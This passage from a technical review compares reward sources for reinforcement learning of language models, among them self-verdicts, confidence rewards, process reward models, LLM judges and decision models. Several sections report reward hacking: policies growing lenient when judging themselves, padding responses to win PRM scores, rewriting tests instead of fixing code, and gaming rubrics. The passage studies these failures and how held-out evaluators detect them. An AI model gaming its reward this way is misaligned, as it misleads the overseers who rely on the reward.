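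Another advantage of comparisons is that the judge can't raise the reward by approving everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how yes-or-no verdicts can fail when the same weights write and judge the responses. The reward rises if the responses improve or if the verdicts become more lenient, and ordinary training doesn't favor one over the other. Without safeguards, the model drifted toward answering "yes" to almost every check, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps.

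### Checking the verdicts against the environment

*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside score to discourage the policy from judging its own actions too leniently. The method, MISE, trains agents for text-based tasks such as cooking a meal in a simulated house. The environment gives points for chopping a tomato but none for picking up the knife first, so after each attempt the policy reviews everything that happened and gives each action +1 or −1.

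A second reward then trains the verdicts:

calibration reward = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × gap) − 1

The gap is the difference between the share of available points the agent earned and the share of its actions it rated +1. "Clip" limits the result to between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 20 percent of the points but rates 60 percent of its actions +1 has a gap of 0.4 and a calibration reward of −0.2. The reward is the full +1 for any gap up to 0.1.

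The table shows average success on unseen tasks in three environments.

| Model | Before training (%) | Environment's score alone (%) | With the policy's verdicts (%) | With calibrated verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 23.1 | 22.3 | 27.4 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.7 | 22.2 | 23.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 9.7 | 20.7 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

Training on the uncalibrated verdicts helped two models a little and the third more. It also led LLaMA3-8B to overuse the command that lists what the agent is carrying. The model approved this command 81 percent of the time, although it rarely advances the task. The command made up 8.5 percent of the model's actions before training, 24.3 percent after training on uncalibrated verdicts, and 14.3 percent after training on calibrated ones.

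Calibration also improved the verdicts. On 764 actions that Yao, Huang and colleagues labelled by hand, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rose from 67 to 72 percent with calibration and fell to 66 percent without it. The improvement is modest, probably because the formula depends only on how many actions the policy approves. A policy could earn the full calibration reward by approving the right number of actions at random. Since calibration needs the environment's score, a trainer can't use MISE without an outside measure of success.

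### Mistakes that the writer and the judge share

A policy that judges its own steps is evaluating the kind of text it generates, so unfamiliar prefixes should be less of a problem than for a PRM trained on another model's solutions. It can still misjudge them, though. If the policy tends to write "48" after "60 − 18 =", the same weights may also lead it to accept that step when judging it.

Suppose the policy writes 100 lines, of which 10 contain this error. When it judges its own lines, it approves all 90 correct ones and 8 of the 10 faulty ones. A separate judge, whose mistakes are unrelated to the policy's, misjudges 10 percent of the correct lines and 10 percent of the faulty ones.

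| | Policy as judge | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 92 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Faulty lines approved | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The policy is the more accurate judge overall, but a reward based on its verdicts would reinforce most of its errors. Asking it several times and taking a vote would remove random slips but not a mistaken belief. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes the same distinction for verifiers in general, noting that a policy can learn to exploit a systematic error but not a random one.

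*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they favoured their own answers over other models' answers. This bias was stronger on average when their own answers were wrong, so a general preference for their own style can't fully explain it.

Using other models as judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), combining several judges that have no reference answers can't restore reliability, because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks.

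Self-judgment is safer when checking is much easier than solving. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, and used the models' own verdicts as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around training step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but they recovered and the policy kept improving. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters went from just over 60 percent accuracy to over 80 with either of two judging prompts, while the base model learned with only one of them. However, a short program can check these puzzles exactly, so the result is mainly useful as a guide to other tasks where checking is easy but hard to automate.

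### Five ways to reward confidence

The second method rewards the policy for its confidence in what it writes, without using a verdict. In 2025, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* introduced Intuitor, which uses a confidence measure called self-certainty as its only reward. On mathematics, it reportedly matched GRPO trained with an answer key.

The table gives the main formulas. The last column uses the earlier pencil example, where the only possible tokens are "48", with probability 0.88, and "42", with probability 0.12.

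| Reward | Formula | Value at "48" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average over tokens of the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the policy's | 0.43 |
| Low token entropy | average over tokens of the sum of p × log p for every possible next token | −0.37 |
| Low trajectory entropy | average over tokens of log(probability of the token written) | −0.13 |
| Probability | product of the probabilities of the tokens written | 0.88 |
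| Agreement | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 | – |

For self-certainty, the KL divergence at one position is

−(1 ÷ V) × sum of log(V × p)

where V is the number of possible tokens and the sum covers all of them. It is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the policy concentrates its probability on a few.

Self-certainty and token entropy are computed from the whole distribution, so their values at this position are the same whether the policy writes "48" or the correct "42". Trajectory entropy and probability give "48" a better score than "42".

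The first three could score each step separately, but the usual methods average them over the response and give every token the same advantage. Experiments with these methods therefore test whether confidence indicates a correct answer, but not whether it can be used to locate a faulty step.

### How a mistake at 70 percent becomes certain

He and colleagues argue that all such rewards *sharpen* the policy, meaning they strengthen its existing preferences. The simplest case mathematically is a reward for agreeing with the majority. Suppose the policy answers 8 to the pencil problem 70 percent of the time and 7, the right answer, 30 percent of the time. In a group of ten responses with those proportions, the seven wrong ones get a reward of 1 and the three right ones get 0. GRPO's advantages are then +0.65 for each wrong response and −1.53 for each right one.

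With a KL penalty of weight β that keeps the policy close to its previous version, the best policy for this reward gives the majority answer a new probability:

new probability = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here p is the old probability. If β is 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.7. The table tracks the wrong answer over three rounds under two rewards, one based on agreement and one based on an answer key.

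| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rewarding agreement | 70% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| Wrong answer, using an answer key | 70% | 46% | 24% | 10% |

Actual training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. He et al. prove that the policy ends up always giving its initial majority answer if that answer remains the majority throughout and its probability rises in every round. The first assumption requires large groups, because with eight responses the right answer in this example would outvote the wrong one about 6 percent of the time. The second must mean that the probability keeps rising substantially, since it could rise in every round and still level off below 100 percent.

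Sharpening helps when the majority answer is right. Suppose the policy gives the right answer with 70 percent probability on 60 of 100 problems, and a wrong answer with 70 percent probability on the other 40. Its accuracy starts at 54 percent and rises to 60 as those probabilities approach 100 percent. Majority voting would have reached 60 percent from the start, so in this ideal case the policy learns to give in one attempt the answer it could already find by voting.

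He et al. tested confidence as a reward by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 math problems, one at a time, and rewarding low trajectory entropy. On 22 problems, the policy only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Why accuracy can collapse

The theorem predicts that accuracy will level off, but in longer training accuracy often falls sharply. The theorem treats each problem separately, whereas real updates change the policy's responses to every problem. A policy can also raise its confidence in ways that have nothing to do with the answer.

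In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems for 300 steps, or about six passes through the data, using token entropy, trajectory entropy or self-certainty as the reward. Accuracy rose quickly during the first pass with all three rewards, then collapsed, first with token entropy, next with trajectory entropy and last with self-certainty. The entropy-trained policies repeated themselves without solving the problem, since repeated text is easy to predict. The self-certainty policy added new, unrelated questions to its responses.

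They also found almost no correlation between the average reward and true accuracy during training for any of the three. After self-certainty training, the policy was more confident in both its right and wrong responses. A trainer without an answer key would therefore see the reward rising and have no warning of the collapse.

The next table gives accuracy after six passes. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on MATH, and the 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems. Minerva-Math is a set of quantitative science questions. PRISM, in the last column, adds the advantages from self-certainty to those from a PRM.

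| Model and benchmark | Before training (%) | Self-certainty (%) | GRPO with an answer key (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 68.6 | 1.1 | 84.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 57.8 | 12.4 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva-Math | 9.6 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 57.1 | 46.6 | 67.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 61.4 | 69.8 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Minerva-Math | 12.1 | 36.8 | 34.2 | 37.9 |

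The larger model improved on two of the three benchmarks with self-certainty alone, so a collapse within six passes isn't inevitable. The comparison also uses the final version of each model, and self-certainty would have looked much better if training had stopped after the first pass. However, the trainer would have needed some labelled problems to know when to stop.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Self-certainty and agreement lasted longest before the fall. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Even with the most stable settings they could find for agreement, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

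### When confidence still helps

With agreement as the reward, He and colleagues found that runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 training steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. They suggest that a small set changes the policy's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. The stability on small sets makes the method suitable for adapting a model to a small set of unlabelled problems that it has to answer.

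Training on 32 problems improved accuracy on other competition problems even when almost all the majority answers to the training problems were wrong. The policy became more certain of those wrong answers, but the general increase in certainty seems to have helped on problems where it already leaned toward the right answer.

The time a model trains before collapsing may also help predict how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under the agreement reward gained more from ordinary training. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as running the full training on every model. He et al. say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 percent of the rewards match the true ones, which a trainer can't measure without the answers.

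Confidence can also supplement another reward. When Ghimire and colleagues used the PRM alone, the 3-billion-parameter policy stopped putting its final answer in the required box, so the answer checker marked it wrong. Adding self-certainty restored the format, perhaps because the policy was already confident about the format. The restored format probably explains much of PRISM's advantage over the PRM alone, with which the model scored 0.4 percent on Minerva-Math.

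In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make confidence more reliable without an outside signal. A few very certain passages can give a response high average confidence even if the policy was unsure of the rest. Their method, SIF, therefore sorts each response's tokens from most to least certain and compares responses at several levels of this ranking. A response is rewarded only if it wins at enough levels against at least three-quarters of the others in its group. The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks.

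| Model | Before training (%) | Self-certainty, best version (%) | Agreement, best version (%) | SIF, final version (%) | GRPO with an answer key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF beat plain self-certainty on all three models, even though the comparison used self-certainty's best checkpoint and SIF's last. Self-certainty needed that advantage because on two of the models its accuracy on held-out MATH problems eventually fell to zero while the reward kept rising. SIF's lead over GRPO on the Qwen models is harder to believe. GRPO learns from an answer key, which is better evidence of correctness than confidence is, so the GRPO runs may have been weaker than they could have been. SIF also can't correct a mistake the policy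 makes confidently throughout, because it still rewards a wrong response that is more certain than the others at every level.

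## When is an external evaluator still worth its cost?

An external evaluator might catch the mistakes that a policy makes confidently, because it can have knowledge the policy lacks, such as human labels or the text of a cited source, and because its own mistakes may be different. It can also assess work that has no answer key. Finally, training the policy doesn't change a separate, frozen evaluator, whereas a policy that judges itself can become more lenient with each update. Overseers can keep such an evaluator out of training and use it to check whether a rising reward reflects better work. (Updating the evaluator jointly with the policy gives up some of this stability.)

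### Do different models make different mistakes?

Suppose a policy answers 60 of 100 problems correctly. If an external judge accepts 95 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, 78 percent of the answers it accepts are right. If the policy judges itself and accepts the same share of right answers but 80 percent of the wrong ones, the figure is 64 percent.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement over the original 60 percent the *verifier gain*. In tests with 37 models and nine benchmarks, the gain was generally smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same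 knowledge as giving it. However, answer keys are easiest to get in mathematics, which can reduce the need for a judge there.

A judge from another family still shares many of the policy's errors. If two models accept shares p and q of a set of false statements, the share that both accept is

p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p)) × √(q × (1 − q))

where r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a policy and a judge each accept 30 percent of false statements. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 16.6 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5 percent, while halving the judge's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 10.4 percent. A more accurate judge therefore helps more here than a more different one.

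Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula to analyse 15 open models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They trained small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Because the models judged fixed statements, the test does not measure bias toward their own writing, where a separate judge should help most.

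The benefit of using another model as the evaluator may shrink over time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as capability increases.

Even an evaluator with a very different design may not help much. A *decision model* answers a multiple-choice question by giving a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares one such model, Jev, with three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were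 independent. Some of these errors may only reflect rating conventions that nobody had explained to the models. Still, sending Jev's least confident cases to an LLM judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

### Adding a PRM to an answer key

In mathematics with an answer key, an external evaluator has less to add because the outcome reward is already accurate. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, nevertheless improved on GRPO by adding scores from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM. Their method, PRPO, cuts each response at up to five points where the policy was especially uncertain and scores the segments:

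advantage of a token = (segment's score − 0.5) ÷ 0.289 + (outcome reward − group's mean outcome reward)

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 64.4 percent with PRPO and 61.2 percent with GRPO. Most of this gain doesn't require separate credit for each segment, since adding a response's average PRM score to its outcome reward gave 64.0 percent. The 1.5B model's GRPO result also comes from the second pass through the data, while its PRPO result comes from the eighth. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is more convincing because PRPO led by 72.0 to 69.8 percent with four passes, compared with nine for GRPO.

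Without the outcome reward, the larger model's responses shrank to meaningless strings. Ding and colleagues suggest that low scores for early segments made the policy less likely to reach the later ones. But including the outcome reward doesn't guarantee stability. The smaller model reached only 29.8 percent when they cut responses into equal pieces and 2.4 percent when they cut them at random.

With the PRM, each training step also used about 3.5 times as much GPU time. A GRPO step took 46.8 seconds on eight H200 GPUs, while a step with the PRM took 80.8 seconds and needed eight more GPUs. Ding and colleagues didn't test what GRPO could achieve with that much extra compute.

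### Using the scores to choose responses

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses PRM scores only to choose which responses to train on. Its method, PROF, separates correct responses from incorrect ones. It keeps the correct responses with the highest average step scores, along with either a random sample of the incorrect ones or those with the lowest scores. GRPO then trains on the selected responses using only outcome rewards. The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

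| Model | GRPO (%) | PRM score added to reward (%) | PROF, right answers filtered (%) | PROF, both filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

(The paper prints 50.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model with right answers filtered, but its five scores average 50.4.)

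In the PROF experiments, adding the PRM score to the reward gave worse results than GRPO for all three models, although nearly the same method helped in the PRPO experiments. Response length may explain the difference. The policy in the PROF experiments learned to write long, repetitive solutions that the PRM scored highly. In the PRPO experiments, Ding and colleagues penalised responses longer than 1,024 tokens, which would have discouraged this.

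PROF doesn't reward the policy directly for a high PRM score, so the PRM's errors do less damage. With a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 51.0 percent. But the PRM is a fairly rough filter. When Ye and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of a set of correct responses, they removed 66 percent of those Claude judged to have faulty reasoning, compared with about 50 percent expected from discarding half at random. After training, Claude found faults in 6 percent of PROF's correct responses and 8 percent of GRPO's.

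Ye and colleagues also compared the methods at equal cost, counting sampling, training and PRM scoring. PROF scored 16 responses and trained on eight, while GRPO trained on all 16, and PROF's gain was larger by almost 2 points. This is good evidence that a PRM can be worth running if someone else has already built it. PROF has no results without outcome rewards because it needs them to separate right answers from wrong ones.

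### An evaluator that worked alone

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, train an evaluator to predict how much a prefix helps. Six small models, averaging about 2 billion parameters, tried each problem eight times with the prefix and eight times without it:

gain from a prefix = success rate with the prefix − success rate without it

Zhou and colleagues averaged the gains over the six models, after adjusting for their different scales, and used them to rank prefixes of the same problem. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter evaluator, the *prefix utility model* (PUM), on 280,000 of these comparisons. In reinforcement learning, each segment's reward is the change in PUM's score over that segment.

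Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with several evaluators, with and without outcome rewards. PQM, an earlier method, predicts the value of a prefix instead of its gain. The table gives accuracy on 902 test problems.

| Evaluator | With outcome reward (%) | Without outcome reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.2 | – |
| Ordinary PRM | 53.6 | 47.9 |
| PQM | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| PUM | 58.1 | 57.2 |

PUM alone beat GRPO, and the policy solved only eight more problems when the outcome reward was added. With either the PRM or PQM alone, the policy improved at first but then learned to write longer responses that scored well and were wrong more often. PUM may have avoided this because it rewards only changes in score.

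This is the best evidence among these studies that an external step reward can work without an outcome reward during training. The step reward still depended on an answer key, because the small models' success rates came from checking their answers against the key.

PUM helped most where outcome rewards provide almost no information, which is where Setlur and colleagues had predicted that a prover other than the policy would help most. On 5,700 problems that the policy had failed in all 16 attempts, PUM alone was about 21 points ahead of GRPO after 20 training steps. GRPO needed about 5.4 times as many steps to approach the same accuracy.

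### Twelve cents per training iteration

Jev can also score steps. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked Jev whether each of an agent's actions made progress toward the task. Their method, DM-PRM, standardises the resulting probabilities over a group of attempts and adds them to the usual advantage. Nobody had to label steps or train an evaluator for these tasks.

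Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. They added DM-PRM to GRPO and to GiGPO and GraphGPO, two methods that derive step credit from outcomes. GiGPO compares attempts that pass through the same state, and GraphGPO connects the visited states in a graph. Each cell gives the success rate before and after adding DM-PRM.

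| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms (%) | ALFWorld, new rooms (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

DM-PRM's gains over GRPO are large, but GiGPO achieves most of the ALFWorld improvement without an external evaluator. DM-PRM adds 2 to 7 points over the two stronger methods. Most of the WebShop test goals also appeared in training, but on goals kept out of training, DM-PRM still raised GRPO's success from 69.2 to 77.0 percent, with one run of each.

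Scoring the 128 attempts in a training iteration took about ten seconds and cost about $0.12. A full ALFWorld run cost less than $20 in fees. It finished 4 to 10 hours sooner than GRPO because the agent learned to complete tasks in fewer actions. At the same price per step, scoring the 440,000 math responses in the SPRO training run would cost about $150, compared with about $520 for the GRPO run's GPU time. External step rewards are therefore no longer generally too expensive, though large judges that write out their reasoning can still be. At 50 times Jev's price, the ALFWorld fees would exceed $900.

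Although Jev's price is low, its scores may not be accurate enough in mathematics, which Fan and colleagues didn't try in training. The price excludes the vendor's cost of building Jev, and the vendor could change the price or withdraw the model.

Every run Fan and colleagues report used outcome rewards, and they also gave Jev the outcome of each attempt. The kind of action explained 39 percent of the variation in Jev's scores, compared with 7 percent for the outcome, so Jev wasn't just repeating the outcome. However, the experiments can't show how well Jev would work without that information.

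How the scores were compared also mattered. In WebShop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored lower than searches. When Fan and colleagues compared all actions with one another, purchases fell from 39 to 23 of 128 attempts within three iterations. Comparing purchases only with other purchases fixed this. In ALFWorld, a simple rule that rewarded any new action with an effect did worse than plain GRPO. After 60 iterations, success in familiar rooms was 11.4 percent with the rule, 37.1 percent with plain GRPO and 72.1 percent with Jev.

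### Comparing the sources of reward

The compute figures below come from different experiments, so they give only a rough idea of the relative costs.

| Source | Information needed | Extra compute | Exposure to mismatch | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | answer key, tests or formal rules | almost none for a math answer; 40% of the training step for Lean proofs | none | accepts a right answer with faulty reasoning |
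| Frozen PRM | step labels, or an answer key and a completer | 20–60 seconds on a 272-second GRPO step, plus labelling | high | gives high scores to padding |
| LLM judge | criteria and the judge's knowledge | about 230–2,700 seconds on the same step | moderate, from unfamiliar text | accepts plausible errors or misses what the criteria omit |
| Decision model | a question for each type of task | under 2% of training time in ALFWorld | moderate, from unfamiliar text | shares LLM judges' errors |
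| Policy finishing its own prefixes | answer key | training steps 1.9–4.75 times as long as PPO's | none if the attempts are fresh | gives noisy scores, or none if every attempt fails |
| Self-teacher | correct answer or other feedback | one more reading of each response | low | penalises useful checking |
| Policy's own verdicts or confidence | none | almost none for confidence; more for written verdicts | low | reinforces confident mistakes |

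In programming, a policy can also pass an exact verifier by rewriting the tests instead of correcting the program, and the survey of reward hacking by Wang, Tian and colleagues includes such cases. An exact verifier is therefore reliable only if the policy can't change the tests.

Several of the most useful comparisons at equal compute are missing. PROF's test covers only GRPO, so it doesn't show whether a PRM is a better use of compute than finishing the policy's own prefixes or using a self-teacher. Zhou and colleagues don't compare PUM with a GRPO run given the compute used for labelling and scoring. Fan and colleagues don't have the policy answer the questions they put to Jev, so it's unclear how much of the gain requires an external model. They also compare Jev's cost with an LLM judge's, but don't train an agent with the judge.

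### Competition mathematics with answer keys

A team training a 7-billion-parameter policy on competition problems with known answers should start with outcome rewards from an exact verifier, since they take almost no compute and are hard to exploit. If a suitable PRM is already available, the team could then use it to choose among correct responses, as PROF does. The conflicting results above suggest that adding the PRM's scores directly to the reward is riskier.

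The strongest reason to add an external step reward is that the policy never solves some problems, so its own completions provide no signal on them. Alternatively, the policy can act as its own teacher when given a worked solution, but this can discourage models that think at length from checking their work.

Building a new evaluator is harder to justify. PUM's labels required 6.72 million completions from small models. If all the solutions were about equally long, generating these would take roughly two-thirds as many operations as the 432-step GRPO run used on responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. A team planning several runs could spread that work over them, but the learned Lean evaluators didn't save as much as they took to build until the sixth run. If the reasoning itself matters, as in a tutoring system, the team would need a PRM or judge even if it didn't improve final accuracy.

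### Long reports without answer keys

An external evaluator is much easier to justify when the policy searches the web and writes a ten-page report, particularly if the evaluator can read the sources. There is no final answer to match, and the policy's confidence doesn't show whether the sources support what it wrote.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains a report-writing policy with GRPO. An LLM judge scores each report against criteria written for that question, and smaller rewards cover citations, format and the use of search tools. Scoring each citation separately would let the trainer penalise the faulty sentence instead of the whole report.

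This need not be expensive. If a report has 40 cited claims and the evaluator reads 2,000 tokens to check each one, Jev would cost about a third of a cent per report at $0.042 per million tokens. Over 150 iterations of 128 reports, the total would be about $65, or $3,200 with a judge that costs 50 times as much. The team would first have to test whether Jev can check citations accurately. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) finds that cheaper LLM judges can match the best ones when the criteria are clear. But its reference labels come from a council of six LLM judges, so an error they share would count as correct. A team should label at least a few hundred citations by hand before trusting any of these models.

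Citation checks also don't reveal whether a source is wrong or the report leaves out something important. A broader rubric can cover some of this, but it creates new ways to earn reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, with a weak judge, the reward can rise without a matching rise in scores from a separate panel of judges from several model families. A stronger judge didn't solve the problem when the rubric was incomplete. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Most of the gains were on criteria about whether something is present in the response.

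The team should keep a second evaluator out of training and use it to compare reports from the original and current policies every few dozen steps. This evaluator should preferably come from another model family and not see the training rubric. If the training reward rises while the second evaluator increasingly prefers the original policy's reports, the team should pause training and have people read a sample. People should also read some reports when the two evaluators agree, because both may have missed the same mistake.
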